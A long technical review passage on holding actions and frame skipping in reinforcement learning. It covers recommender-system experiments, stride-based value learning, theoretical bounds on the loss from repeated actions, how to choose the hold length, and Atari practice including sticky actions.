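An agent can still learn from the individual steps within a hold. Whitney and colleagues also tell their value network how many steps of the current action sequence the agent has carried out. The network can then learn from every step, because the value partway through a sequence is the reward from its remaining steps plus the value of what comes next. Metelli and colleagues learn the values of held actions from recordings of single steps. For a hold of k steps, their method updates each value k times. In k − 1 of these updates it uses the value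 of repeating the action in the next state, and in the other it uses the value of the best action there. The same recordings therefore work for any hold length. Both techniques get more out of the same number of steps, though neither removes the noise in the rewards.

### The aggregation experiments

Mladenov and colleagues tested holding on the Choc-Kale model with increasing amounts of noise in the observed satisfaction. They compared ordinary Q-learning with agents that held each recommendation for 3 or 5 steps, at discount factors of 0.95 and 0.99. They divided satisfaction into 50 intervals and trained 10 policies for each setting. Each policy learned from 30,000 recommendations, counting repeats, so an agent that held for 5 steps made only 6,000 choices. The agents explored by choosing at random. After training, the researchers measured each policy's discounted return over 100 runs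 of 1,000 recommendations.

Holding actions improved returns by up to nearly a factor of two, with the largest gain at γ = 0.99. Penalizing the agent for switching actions, while leaving it free to switch at any step, gave smaller improvements.

In a further experiment, the agent had less direct control. Each item had a "kaleness" score between 0 and 1, and at each step the user chose from seven items with scores close to that of the last one consumed. The agent only set a target score and nudged the user towards it. Holding the target for 3 or 5 steps at γ = 0.95 helped about as much as holding an action did in the two-action experiment.

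Both simulate an invented user whose satisfaction changes slowly by design. Mladenov and colleagues suspect that holding helped in a second way besides widening the gap, because the agents that held their actions also did so while exploring and therefore learned from different data. They think this could explain why holding did so much better than a switching penalty.

When the system picks Choc or Kale at random for every recommendation, the two mostly cancel out. The standard deviation of p is about 2.3, and satisfaction usually stays between 0.36 and 0.64. When the system holds each random pick for five recommendations, the standard deviation of p at the moments of choice rises to about 5.1, and satisfaction usually stays between 0.22 and 0.78. The agent that holds its actions gets far more data from very satisfied and very dissatisfied users. Training an agent on this same data but letting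 it choose afresh at every step would show how much of the improvement came from the data alone.

This problem arises only when the agent doesn't see the full state. Mladenov and colleagues note that if it did, the recorded steps could be rearranged to imitate any way of exploring. They recommend holding actions during data collection because, when the agent sees only a noisy or incomplete summary of the state, the values it learns depend on how it behaved while collecting the data.

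### Strides that are too short or too long

In later work on learning from recordings, looking several steps ahead at once also made choices clearer, but only up to a point. The agent in these studies has to use a fixed set of recorded movements to learn how to reach any goal, such as a place in a maze. It receives a reward of −1 at every step until it arrives. One part of the agent picks a subgoal on the way, and another part chooses the movements that lead there. The first part prefers subgoals with a higher value than the current state.

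*Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2025) examines why HIQL, an existing agent of this kind, failed in large mazes. In many of them, HIQL reached the goal less than 20% of the time, but about 90% of the time when the researchers supplied good subgoals, so it could follow subgoals but was bad at choosing them. Far from the goal, its value estimates were so noisy that a state closer to the goal often had a lower estimated value than one further away, which gave the estimated advantage of a good subgoal the wrong sign.

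The remedy was to learn the values with a stride. The agent compares each recorded state with the state k steps later, rather than the next one, and treats the whole jump as one step. This differs from holding an action because the k recorded steps can contain any movements. The stride affects only how the agent learns the values it uses to choose subgoals, and the agent still chooses a movement at every step. Unlike a hold, a jump also counts as only one reward of −1 and one discount, however many steps it covers.

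In one large maze with a simulated ant, a stride of 15 raised the share of correctly ordered state pairs from 75% to 97%, and the success rate from 4% to 75%. Since the agent discounts only once per jump, the stride also gives later rewards more weight. To test whether this alone explained the gain, Ahn and colleagues kept single steps and changed the discount factor to γ^(1/15). The share of correctly ordered pairs was then 76% and the success rate 3%, so the jumps themselves mattered. As the stride got longer, the ordering generally improved at first and then got worse.

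In October 2026, Dutenhefner, Shehmar and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, gave a formula that explains this. If the goal is d steps away and a subgoal brings the agent Δ steps closer, then in an idealized model the subgoal's advantage is

γ^((d−Δ)/k) × (1 − γ^(Δ/k)) / (1−γ)

The first factor measures how much discounting has weakened the signal from the goal, and it approaches 1 as the stride grows. The second measures how clearly the values separate the two states. It approaches zero as the stride grows, because Δ steps of progress become a smaller fraction of a jump. The advantage is therefore close to zero when the stride is far too short or far too long for the distance. The best stride is roughly −d ln γ, which is proportional to the distance.

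With γ = 0.99 and a subgoal 25 steps closer, the advantages are:

| Distance to goal | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 0.001 | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| 50 steps | 17.3 | 2.4 | 0.25 |

No single stride is best at both distances. A long stride fails here because each jump counts as one step, which compresses the values, whereas a long hold fails because it keeps the agent from reacting.

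Dutenhefner and colleagues also trained a separate value function for each stride and measured how well its advantages ranked subgoals by actual progress. In every environment they tested, the best stride grew with the distance to the goal. It peaked at 3 in a maze with the simulated ant and at 13 in one with a simulated humanoid.

They then trained one value function that takes the stride as an input, and let the agent weigh the advantages from five strides between 3 and 21. Across a standard set of tasks, the average success rate was 7 percentage points higher than with the fixed strides that Ahn and colleagues had tuned for each environment. But a well-chosen fixed stride did better in one large humanoid maze, succeeding 82% of the time against 73% for the combined strides.

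## What is lost when the agent cannot switch quickly?

An agent that chooses at every step can repeat its last action, so it can do anything that an agent holding its actions can do. Holding therefore never raises the best possible return and often lowers it. Mladenov and colleagues, Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues, and Metelli and colleagues have each proved a limit on this loss, and all three proofs use the same simple policy. Under this policy, the agent takes the best one-step action for the current state, holds it for k steps and then chooses again in the same way. The best policy that holds actions for k steps does at least as well, so its loss is no larger.

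The policy's total loss is again the discounted sum of the one-step losses V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) along its path. The first step of each hold adds no loss because the action is the best one in that state, so all of the loss comes from the k − 1 repeats.

### A limit from slowly changing values

Theorem 1 of Mladenov and colleagues limits the loss in terms of L, the most that an action's value can change in one step:

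V\*(s) − Vₖ\*(s) ≤ 2kL/(1−γ)

where Vₖ\* is the best value an agent can reach when it holds every action for k steps. The proof considers two cases at the start of each hold. If the best action leads by at least 2kL, no rival can overtake it during the hold, so the repeats cost nothing. If it leads by less, its value can fall by L at each step while a rival's value rises by L, so it can end up at most 2kL behind. The proof then charges 2kL for every step the agent ever takes, which adds up to 2kL/(1−γ).

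At k = 1 and γ = 0.99, the theorem allows a loss of 200L, although an agent that chooses at every step loses nothing. The excess comes from charging every step the same amount. After j repeats the action can be only 2jL behind, and on the first step it isn't behind at all. Charging each step by its place in the hold gives a tighter limit, which is zero at k = 1:

2L(γ + 2γ² + … + (k−1)γᵏ⁻¹)/(1−γᵏ)

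Theorem 1 has the same weakness as Theorem 2, because the printed definition of L covers only the action that the agent takes. Suppose an agent stands in a corridor outside a room. "Enter" takes it into the room but earns nothing, and has no effect once the agent is inside. "Collect" earns 1 per step in the room and does nothing in the corridor. With γ = 0.99, "enter" is worth 99 in both places and "collect" never moves the agent, so the printed L is zero and the theorem implies no loss. But an agent that holds each action for four steps wastes three steps in the room before it can collect, and its return falls from 99 to 96.1. The remedy is the same as for Theorem 2.

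### The price of inertia

Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues measure the cost of a repeat directly. Let Q\*(s, aa) be the value of taking action a twice from state s and acting optimally afterwards. The price of inertia is the largest loss that one repeat can cause anywhere in the task:

Δ = max over s and a of [ Q\*(s, a) − Q\*(s, aa) ]

Their Lemma 2 then limits the total loss:

V\*(s) − Vₖ\*(s) ≤ Δ (1−γᵏ⁻¹) / ((1−γ)(1−γᵏ))

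The proof first deals with a single hold and then adds up all of them.

1. Holding a for two steps instead of one costs at most Δ, by definition.
2. Suppose that holding any action for m steps instead of one costs at most some amount C. A hold of m + 1 steps is one step of a followed by a hold of m steps from the next state. Replacing those m steps by a single one saves at most C, discounted by γ. What remains is a hold of two steps, which costs at most Δ. The total is at most Δ + γC.
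3. Starting from two steps and applying this repeatedly, a hold of k steps costs at most Δ(1 + γ + … + γᵏ⁻²).
4. New holds begin at steps 0, k, 2k and so on, so their costs carry the discounts 1, γᵏ, γ²ᵏ and so on. Adding them up divides the cost of one hold by 1 − γᵏ, which gives the lemma.

The factor multiplying Δ is a discounted count of the steps on which the agent repeats itself. With γ = 0.99, the limits are:

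| k | Theorem 1 as printed | Theorem 1, charged by step | Price of inertia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200L | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 400L | 99L | 50Δ |
| 4 | 800L | 297L | 75Δ |
| 8 | 1,600L | 689L | 88Δ |

The last column cannot exceed 100Δ. Half of all steps are already repeats at k = 2, and Δ is the largest loss from any single repeat, no matter how late in the hold it comes. The limits based on L keep growing for much longer because they allow the held action to get worse with each step.

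Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues also prove that their limit is tight. For any Δ, any discount factor γ and any k of at least 2, they construct a task with k states where the loss equals the limit exactly, so no better limit is possible from Δ, γ and k alone. A ring of k places shows how the loss can get this large. The agent starts at a place where every step of waiting brings a penalty of Δ/γ. One move takes it to the next place, where waiting has no penalty, but each further move brings a penalty of Δ/γ. An agent that chooses at every step moves once and then incurs no penalty. An agent that holds each action for k steps has to make k moves, which take it back to where it started, and it incurs the penalty on every repeat forever. Most tasks are nothing like this, and Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues expect the limit to be loose in practice.

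Either L or Δ can be zero when the other is large. Suppose a task has one state and two buttons, which earn 1 and 0. Values never change, so L is zero, and Theorem 1 correctly predicts no loss, since the agent can hold the good button forever. But pressing the bad button a second time loses 0.99, so Δ is 0.99 and Lemma 2 allows a loss of up to 75 at k = 4. If rewards instead rise and fall sharply whatever the agent does, L is large but Δ is zero, because no choice matters.

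The button example also shows a connection between Δ and the action gap. By step 3, holding a bad action lowers its value by at most Δ(1 + γ + … + γᵏ⁻²). If the best action stays best throughout its own hold and the agent chooses freely afterwards, this is also the most that holding can widen the gap. In the Choc-Kale model, five Chocs in a row widened the gap for a dissatisfied user from about 2 to about 10 because each repeat lowered the value by about 2. If Δ is zero, holding an action can't widen the gap. Ideally, repeating a bad action would lower value much more than repeating a good one, but Δ doesn't separate the two because it is the maximum over all actions. The proof of Lemma 2 needs only the repeats of actions that were best when their hold began, so a version of Δ restricted to those would give a better limit, and it would be zero for the two buttons.

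### Which tasks make a repeat expensive?

An unwanted repeat does little harm if the agent can undo it. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues consider tasks without randomness in which some action always reverses the last one. After an unwanted repeat, the agent can step back and continue from where it wanted to be. It has lost two steps, so Δ is at most 2γ(1+γ)R_max, where R_max is the largest reward or penalty for a single step. This bound is less than 4R_max however far ahead the agent looks. If mistakes are permanent, Δ can be as large as 2γR_max/(1−γ), which is 198R_max at γ = 0.99.

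Even with 4R_max, the bound in Lemma 2 is too large to be useful. At γ = 0.99 and k = 4, it allows a loss of about 300R_max, but the best and worst possible returns are only 200R_max apart. The bound becomes informative when an extra step reduces the return by much less than the largest reward. In a maze where each move has a reward of −1 and reaching the exit earns 100, going one step too far and stepping back reduces the return by only about 2.

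A pit beside the path makes Δ large. The agent may need to walk towards the pit and turn at the last cell. If it is still holding its action at that cell, it falls in. One such cell is enough to set Δ for the whole task, even if the agent rarely goes near it.

Experiments with robots also show that the loss depends on the task. *TARC* (2025) trains agents that choose how long to hold each action and receive a penalty for every new decision. A radio-controlled car that had to drift and park kept its reward high even at about four decisions a second. For a four-legged robot, raising the penalty from 0.001 to 0.005 sharply reduced the number of decisions without lowering its reward, but at 0.05 and above the reward collapsed.

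How much performance is lost also depends on the controller. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (2026) compares several learned controllers at 31.25 and 7.8 decisions a second. FAOC kept most of its performance at the lower rate, while the others lost more. Each decision in these experiments shaped a whole segment of motion, so the controllers weren't simply holding one input for longer.

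### Setting the loss against the gain

A learning agent doesn't reach the best possible return at any k, because its value estimates contain errors. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues compare the loss from these errors with the loss from holding actions. By their Lemma 5, an agent that always picks the action with the highest estimated value loses at most 2εγ/(1−γ), where ε is the largest error in any estimate. At γ = 0.99, this limit is 198ε. If the agent holds each action for k steps, the discount per decision is γᵏ and the limit becomes 2εγᵏ/(1−γᵏ). At k = 4, the limit falls to 48.8ε because the agent makes a quarter as many decisions and so has fewer chances to choose wrongly.

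The numerator should be 2ε, without the γ. With the γ included, the lemma would imply that value errors never reduce the agent's reward when γ = 0, but they can still lead it to press the button that earns 0 instead of the one that earns 1. The correction changes the multipliers to 200 and 50.8 and hardly affects what follows.

Theorem 6 combines the two kinds of loss. It covers an agent that has learned values for the ordinary one-step process but holds its actions when it uses them. Writing C for the factor in Lemma 2, the proof gives

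loss ≤ ΔC + (2γᵏ/(1−γᵏ)) × (ΔC + ε)

The loss from holding actions appears twice. Even the best policy that holds its actions loses the first ΔC. The second arises because the agent's values describe the wrong process, which can increase their error by as much as ΔC.

At k = 4, C is 75.4 and the limit is 3,750Δ + 48.8ε. The limit at k = 1 is 198ε, so holding for four steps has the better guarantee only if Δ is below about ε/25. In the maze, where Δ is about 2, the value estimates would have to be off by at least 50 for holding to have the better guarantee.

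The condition is much easier to meet if the agent learns the values of the held process itself. If the error is still ε, the second ΔC disappears and the limit is 75.4Δ + 48.8ε. Holding then has the better guarantee if Δ is below about 2ε, which in the maze is true once ε is just over 1. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues report that using the same k for learning and acting always worked better in practice. But in preliminary experiments by Metelli and colleagues, a policy learned for one hold length sometimes did better when it acted with a shorter one.

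At γ = 0.99, the limit in Theorem 6 is lowest either at k = 1 or at the longest hold available. The multiplier on Δ is 0 at k = 1, 5,000 at k = 2, 3,750 at k = 4 and 2,190 at k = 8, so both terms of the limit shrink from k = 2 onwards. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues instead expect these limits to be lowest at some intermediate k, on the reasoning that the first term grows with k while the second shrinks.

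Learning the held values doesn't change this if ε is the same at every k. With Δ = ε = 1, the limit falls steadily from 198 at k = 1 to 124 at k = 4, and approaches 100 for very long holds. With Δ = 3 and ε = 1, it rises steadily from 198 towards 300 as k grows. The threshold between falling and rising is Δ = 2γε for every k.

An intermediate optimum appears if the cost of a repeat grows during the hold, as it does in the proof of Theorem 1. The loss charged by step is roughly L(k−1)/(1−γ) when the hold is short compared with the effective horizon, and the loss from value errors is roughly 2ε/(k(1−γ)). Their sum is smallest near

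k = √(2ε/L)

If the value error is 50 times as large as L, the best hold is 10 steps. When the error falls by a factor of four, the best hold is half as long.

All of these calculations assume that the value error doesn't depend on how often the agent decides. Blanchet and colleagues' result for smooth, noisy systems is an exception. In those systems, deciding more often doesn't increase the total loss, so an agent gains nothing by deciding less often. They also prove that any guarantee covering their whole class of problems must include a constant that grows exponentially with the duration of the task. Holding actions wouldn't reduce this constant, because it doesn't shorten the task.

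### The pitted grid world

Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues tested the trade-off in a grid with walls, pits and a goal. The agent chooses to move up, down, left or right. It moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.85, and otherwise in one of the four directions at random. Each step carries a penalty of 1, entering a pit carries a larger penalty, and future rewards are not discounted. The researchers set Δ to 2.13, 10.12 or 55.26 by changing the pit penalty. The lowest value is close to 2, the total penalty for taking one step too far and one step back on a grid without pits or random moves.

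The computed best policy for k = 3 differs from the one for k = 1 mainly near the pits, which are harder to avoid when the agent has to move three times in the same direction. For all three settings of Δ, the loss from holding each action for k steps rose steadily with k. An agent that knew the correct values would do best to choose an action at every step.

Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues then let the agent learn by Q-learning for 6,000 episodes, choosing a random action 5% of the time. To imitate the errors of a neural network, they made randomly chosen pairs of neighboring cells share the same values, so the agent could not tell the two cells apart even if they required different moves. With these errors, the best learned policies had k above 1, although the computed loss at those settings was larger than at k = 1. They found a similar pattern on two more realistic tasks, a two-link pendulum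 called Acrobot and simulated soccer.

The experiment agrees with the general argument but doesn't test the numbers in Theorem 6, which requires a discount factor below 1. The shared values may also favor holding because an agent that chooses at every step can get stuck between two neighboring cells that need different moves, while a held action can carry it past both.

### How far does the state move during a hold?

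Metelli and colleagues start from the observation that a held action is an old decision applied to a new state. Their Theorem 4.1 compares any policy with the same policy held for k steps, and limits the difference in value to

d × γ(1−γᵏ⁻¹) / ((1−γ)(1−γᵏ))

This is γ times the factor in Lemma 2, because both count the repeated steps. The term d measures how much the expected value changes when the agent repeats its last action instead of choosing a new one from the policy. Unlike Δ, d is an average over the states where the agent would repeat its action, so a dangerous cell that the agent rarely visits adds little. Without further assumptions, d can be so large that the limit is useless even at k = 2.

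Their Theorem 4.2 therefore limits d, using four properties of the task and the policy:

- how far the state moves in one step, L_T;
- how much the policy's action changes between nearby states;
- how random the policy is in a single state;
- how sensitive rewards, and through them values, are to changes in state and action.

If the state moves slowly and the policy is smooth and deterministic, the old action is still nearly right, so repeating it does little harm. However, the theorem covers few slow systems when the agent looks far ahead. It requires γ(L_P + 1) to be below 1, where L_P limits how far apart two next states can be relative to the distance between the current ones. At γ = 0.99, L_P has to be below about 0.01. Two robots a meter apart that take the same action would then have to end up within about a centimeter of each other after one step, whereas in a slow system they would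 still be nearly a meter apart. The condition can therefore hold only in fast systems, where L_T, the limit on how far the state can move in one step, is at least about half the width of the whole state space.

### Choosing one hold length

Metelli and colleagues add two limits, one on the loss from holding actions and one on the error of their learning method. The second contains the factor γᵏ/(1−γᵏ), so it shrinks as k grows if everything else stays the same. In principle, the best k minimizes the sum, but the sum contains constants that are unknown for real tasks, so they use a practical score instead.

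Their method learns a separate set of values Qₖ for each candidate k, all from the same recordings of single steps. It then picks the k with the highest score

Bₖ = (average estimated value of the starting states) − (average inconsistency of Qₖ)/(1−γᵏ)

The score combines the return that the agent expects with a penalty for unreliable value estimates. If the estimates were exactly right, more learning updates would leave them unchanged, so the method runs k more updates and measures how much the estimates move. The score comes from a proven lower limit on the policy's true return. However, to compute it from recordings, the researchers had to average over the recorded states rather than the states the new policy would visit, so the score is not a guaranteed lower limit. Computing it requires no further trials in the environment, which is useful when trials are expensive or dangerous.

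The experiments covered eight standard control tasks, with 20 runs each. The table gives the average returns for five of them, where higher is better. The last column shows the average return lost by using the score to choose k instead of using the k that turned out best.

| Task | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 16 | k = 64 | Lost by using the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 170 | 177 | 240 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
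| Mountain Car | −111 | −104 | −97 | −94 | −94 | −137 | 1.9 |
| Lunar Lander | −166 | −13 | 1 | 2 | −44 | −121 | 2.1 |
| Pendulum | −117 | −113 | −154 | −283 | −339 | −377 | 3.5 |
| Walker 2D | 62 | 38 | 63 | 81 | 102 | 97 | 5.1 |

No single hold length suits all of these tasks. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, lengthening the hold from k = 4 to k = 8 took the result from the best to almost the worst, because the pole fell before the agent could correct it. In Lunar Lander, k = 1 was the worst choice. In Walker 2D, a simulated walking figure, holds of 16 steps or more gave the best results. These returns come from policies learned from a limited set of recordings, and a better learner could do best with a different hold length, so the Walker 2D result doesn't mean that walking needs few corrections.

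In Cartpole the score always picked the right k, partly because its penalty for inconsistency corrected the agent's return estimates, which were too high at k = 1 and k = 2. Learning updates that take the highest of several noisy estimates tend to push values up, and shorter holds involve more of these updates. But the score still rated k = 8 and k = 16 too highly compared with k = 1, so it was better at finding the best hold length than at ranking the bad ones.

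The best holding time also depends on how much data the agent has. In a trading task that Metelli and colleagues built from real market prices, holding each action for 2, 4 or 8 steps gave better returns than choosing at every step when the agent learned from 10, 30 or 50 recorded trajectories. With larger sets, choosing at every step was best. More data reduces the errors in the agent's value estimates but not the loss from holding.

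Zhang, Kirschner and colleagues (2022), in *Managing Temporal Resolution in Continuous Value Estimation*, worked out how the best time step depends on the amount of data in a simpler problem. Their agent follows a fixed policy in a continuously changing, noisy system instead of choosing actions, and the task is to estimate the policy's expected cost from B readings. Because B is fixed, taking readings more often misses less of what happens within each run but covers fewer runs, which may be unusual.

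For a simple system that drifts at random for T seconds, the mean squared error with a reading every h seconds is approximately

σ⁴T²h²/4 + σ⁴T⁵/(3hB)

where σ is the strength of the noise. The first term comes from the gaps between readings and the second from having too few runs. The sum is smallest at

h = T(2/(3B))^(1/3)

For runs of 10 seconds and a budget of 10,000 readings, the best interval is about 0.4 seconds, which allows roughly 400 runs with 25 readings each. With a thousand times as many readings, the best interval drops to 0.04 seconds. For discounted tasks that never end, it shrinks more slowly, as B^(−1/5), where B is the total number of readings, so a thousand times as many readings cuts it by a factor of about four.

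Zhang and colleagues then tested eight simulated control tasks that don't fit the proof's assumptions, including making figures walk and swim. Each task had a clear best interval, and in all but one it generally got shorter as the budget grew. They suggest finding the best interval with a small budget and using the B^(−1/3) rule to predict it for a larger one.

The rule doesn't carry over directly to holding actions. The policy in these experiments keeps reacting between readings, so sparse readings make the estimate less accurate but don't slow the agent's reactions. The budget also counts readings rather than time. Ten thousand readings take over an hour of simulated time at intervals of 0.4 seconds, but less than seven minutes at 0.04 seconds. If the main limit is running time rather than the number of readings, the same formula favors reading as often as possible.

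## What did frame skipping do for deep reinforcement learning agents?

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network estimates the values of actions or picks the actions itself. Frame skipping became standard in this field because it saved computation. DeepMind's first Atari agent held each action for k frames, with k = 4 in most games, and 4 is still the usual setting. Later experiments showed that k also has a large effect on how well an agent learns.

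### What the agent sees and does

DeepMind published the best-known version of the procedure in 2015, and danieltakeshi worked out its details from open-source code. At k = 4, one decision runs as follows:

1. The agent picks an action, and the emulator runs four frames with the joystick in that position.
2. The software adds up the rewards from all four frames.
3. It merges the last two frames into one image by keeping the higher value of each pixel, so an object that appears on only one of them still shows.
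4. It turns the image gray and shrinks it from 210 × 160 pixels to 84 × 84.
5. It stacks this image with the three before it, and the agent picks its next action from the stack.

The agent never sees the first two frames of a hold, but it still receives their rewards. The images in the stack are four frames apart, so together they cover about a fifth of a second. At each decision a new image replaces the oldest one, so consecutive inputs share three of their four images.

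Skipping also puts fewer decisions between an action and its reward. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) gives the example of Space Invaders, where a shot may hit an enemy only after a number of steps. If a shot takes 60 frames to land, its reward arrives 60 decisions later at k = 1 and 15 later at k = 4.

### Why four frames, and why three in Space Invaders?

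*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the first deep Q-network, or DQN, a neural network that takes stacked images as input and estimates Q for every joystick action. The paper explains that running the emulator for one frame takes much less computation than choosing an action. By holding each action for k frames, the agent could play roughly k times as many games in about the same time. It used k = 4 in six of the seven games tested.

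Mnih and colleagues made an exception for Space Invaders, using k = 3 because k = 4 made the blinking lasers invisible. They changed no other setting between games. If the lasers appear only on even-numbered frames, an agent that sees frames 1, 5, 9 and 13 misses them all. With k = 3 it sees frames 1, 4, 7 and 10, so the lasers appear in two of the four images in each stack. The 2013 procedure didn't yet include merging frames, which solves the problem without changing k.

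DQN beat all earlier methods on six of the seven games and an expert human player on three. But Mnih and colleagues didn't report scores for other hold lengths, so their results don't show how much frame skipping contributed.

### Three seconds between decisions

Braylan and colleagues varied the hold length on six of the same games, using skips of 0, 20, 60 and 180 frames (k = 1, 21, 61 and 181). At the longest setting, the agent made one decision every three seconds.

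The researchers trained their agents, which were small neural networks, by neuroevolution rather than Q-learning. Neuroevolution tries many networks, keeps the ones that score well and varies them to produce the next generation. In their variant, each hidden neuron came from its own evolving population. The networks received the positions of objects rather than raw pixels, and chose one of nine joystick positions and whether to fire.

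For each game and skip, the researchers ran the process five times, each for 200 generations of 100 episodes. They capped each episode at 50,000 frames, or about 14 minutes of play. To save time, they stopped any agent that had gone 30 seconds without scoring, except in Seaquest, where rewards are rare. A run's score was the highest total any of its agents reached in a single episode, and the researchers averaged this score over the five runs.

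The table shows the best of the four settings for each game. For comparison, it also includes the 2013 DQN and HyperNEAT, an earlier neuroevolution method that chose an action on every frame.

| Game | Best k | Score at that k | HyperNEAT, k = 1 | DQN, average episode | DQN, best episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 61 | 1,663 | 1,737 | 4,092 | 5,184 |
| Breakout | 1 | 34.2 | 43.6 | 168 | 225 |
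| Pong | 1 | 15.4 | 15.2 | 20 | 21 |
| Q*bert | 21 | 3,380 | 2,165 | 1,952 | 4,500 |
| Seaquest | 181 | 2,258 | 2,508 | 1,705 | 1,740 |
| Space Invaders | 61 | 1,912 | 1,481 | 581 | 1,075 |

Agents did best with long holds in four games, including Seaquest, where the best setting left three seconds between decisions. In Pong and Breakout, they did best with no skipping, because the paddle has to stop in exactly the right place to block the ball. Breakout agents with a frame skip of k = 181 always scored 0.

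Braylan and colleagues reported state-of-the-art scores in Q\*bert and Space Invaders, but they compared their best episodes with DQN's average. DQN's best episode in Q\*bert earned 4,500 points, more than their 3,380, so their claim holds only for Space Invaders when best episodes are compared. In Seaquest, a frame skip of k = 181 was the best of the four settings they tried, but HyperNEAT scored more without skipping any frames.

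DeepMind's settings fall within the wide range between frame skips of k = 1 and k = 21. *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* reports slightly weaker results at k = 8 than at k = 4 for agents that read the console's memory.

*Utilizing Skipped Frames in Action Repeats via Pseudo-Actions* (Hashimoto and Tsuruoka, 2021) compared hold lengths of k = 1, 4 and 8 in deep reinforcement learning. Agents learned from images on Breakout, Freeway, a car-racing game and Pendulum, with five runs per setting. Every agent had 400,000 time steps, so those with longer holds made fewer decisions. Repeating actions improved results in every task except Pendulum. Short holds therefore helped in Breakout, although k = 1 had done best there in an earlier experiment where all the other holds lasted a third of a second or longer.

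Hashimoto and Tsuruoka's agents also learned from the frames inside each hold, which standard training discards. When each action is held for four frames (k = 4), a four-frame stretch that starts one frame into a hold contains three frames of the old action and one of the next. They treated this stretch as if the agent had held the average of those actions for all four frames. Joystick inputs have no natural average, so they averaged numerical codes that the network had learned for each input. The extra data made little difference at k = 4 but helped at k = 8, where standard training used only an eighth of the frames and failed completely on Pendulum.

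### Sticky actions

The Atari games in these early experiments were deterministic, so the same inputs from the same starting point always produced the same game. An agent could score well by memorizing a sequence of actions and ignoring the screen. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* cites the experiment by Braylan and colleagues as showing how agents can exploit this. An agent that holds each action for 181 frames (k = 181) makes at most 277 decisions in a 50,000-frame episode, so it has only a short sequence to memorize.

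*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* describes an algorithm called the Brute to show how far memorizing could go. The Brute records every sequence of actions it has tried, replays the best one and occasionally inserts a random action to look for a better one. In an earlier comparison, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

The remedy was sticky actions. On every frame, the emulator ignores the agent's new action with probability 0.25 and repeats the last action it executed. The agent therefore can't know exactly when its action will start. At k = 4, a new action starts on the first frame of its hold 75% of the time, on the second 19%, on the third 5% and on the fourth 1%. In the remaining 0.4% of cases, it never starts. (The formula in the paper for the chance of each delay swaps the 0.25 and the 0.75, which would make an immediate start only 25% likely.)

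The average delay is a third of a frame, or about 6 milliseconds. Holding actions for four frames slows reactions more, since an event at a random moment occurs about two frames, or 33 milliseconds, before the next decision. But a short, unpredictable delay is enough to disrupt a memorized sequence of actions. If the sequence changes its action ten times, all ten changes happen on time in only 6% of games. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, 0.25 was the highest probability at which human testers noticed no lag.

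The table gives average scores after 50 million frames of training, with and without sticky actions.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

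With sticky actions, the Brute's scores fell sharply while DQN's barely changed, so DQN was reacting to the screen even though it held each action for several frames. Braylan and colleagues ran their experiment without sticky actions, so their scores for long holds may partly come from action sequences that happened to work once.

Some researchers had instead made the hold length random, usually 2, 3 or 4 frames. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* objects that the agent still has perfect reaction time at each decision, because its action always takes effect at once. Randomly delaying when actions take effect causes a different problem in Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid and dies by jumping off the edge. With sticky actions, the agent can release the joystick just before it lands at the edge, and the release will probably register in time, but with a random delay the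 old action continues until the delay ends, whatever the agent does.

### Decision rates outside Atari

Researchers also hold actions fixed in the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robot tasks. According to Hashimoto and Tsuruoka, they usually hold each action for 2 to 4 time steps, depending on the task. The PlaNet benchmark, a common way of running the suite, lets researchers choose the hold length k separately for each task. The Dreamer benchmark uses the same k for every task, and researchers consider it harder. PlaNet scores therefore partly reflect a person's knowledge of which k suits each task.

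In fighting games, long holds can look better than they are. In *For How Long Should We Be Punching?*, Nguyen, Driessens and Soemers (2026) trained agents on Street Fighter II, which runs at 60 frames a second. The software they used holds actions for 8 frames by default. Over 100 games against the scripted opponent they had trained against, agents that held each action for 4, 8, 16 and 60 frames won 74%, 89%, 100% and 100%. The 60-frame agent, which made one decision a second, won mostly because the opponent was vulnerable to the same attack over and over.

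The advantage disappeared against 11 characters that the agents hadn't met in training, with average win rates of 14%, 11%, 7% and 10%, in the same order. The discount factor was 0.94 per decision at every k, so the effective horizon grew from about one second at k = 4 to about 17 seconds at k = 60. The agents with longer holds therefore took more distant rewards into account as well as choosing less often.

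The best-known agents for more complex games also made fairly few decisions per second. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team game Dota 2 in April 2019, acted on every fourth frame. Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second, so the agent made a decision every 133 milliseconds, twice the interval for an Atari agent with the same k. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports about 20,000 decisions in a 45-minute game. It also says that many details of the system were set for historical reasons or after preliminary tests, because full experiments were too expensive. The agent's success therefore shows that 7.5 decisions a second were enough to beat the champions, but not that this was the best rate.

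AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, chose with each action when to look at the game again, instead of using a fixed hold length. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that it waited 370 milliseconds on average and sometimes several seconds. In live games, another 110 milliseconds passed between an observation and the resulting action. They acknowledge that the agent could therefore react late to surprises, though it still ranked above 99.8% of human players.

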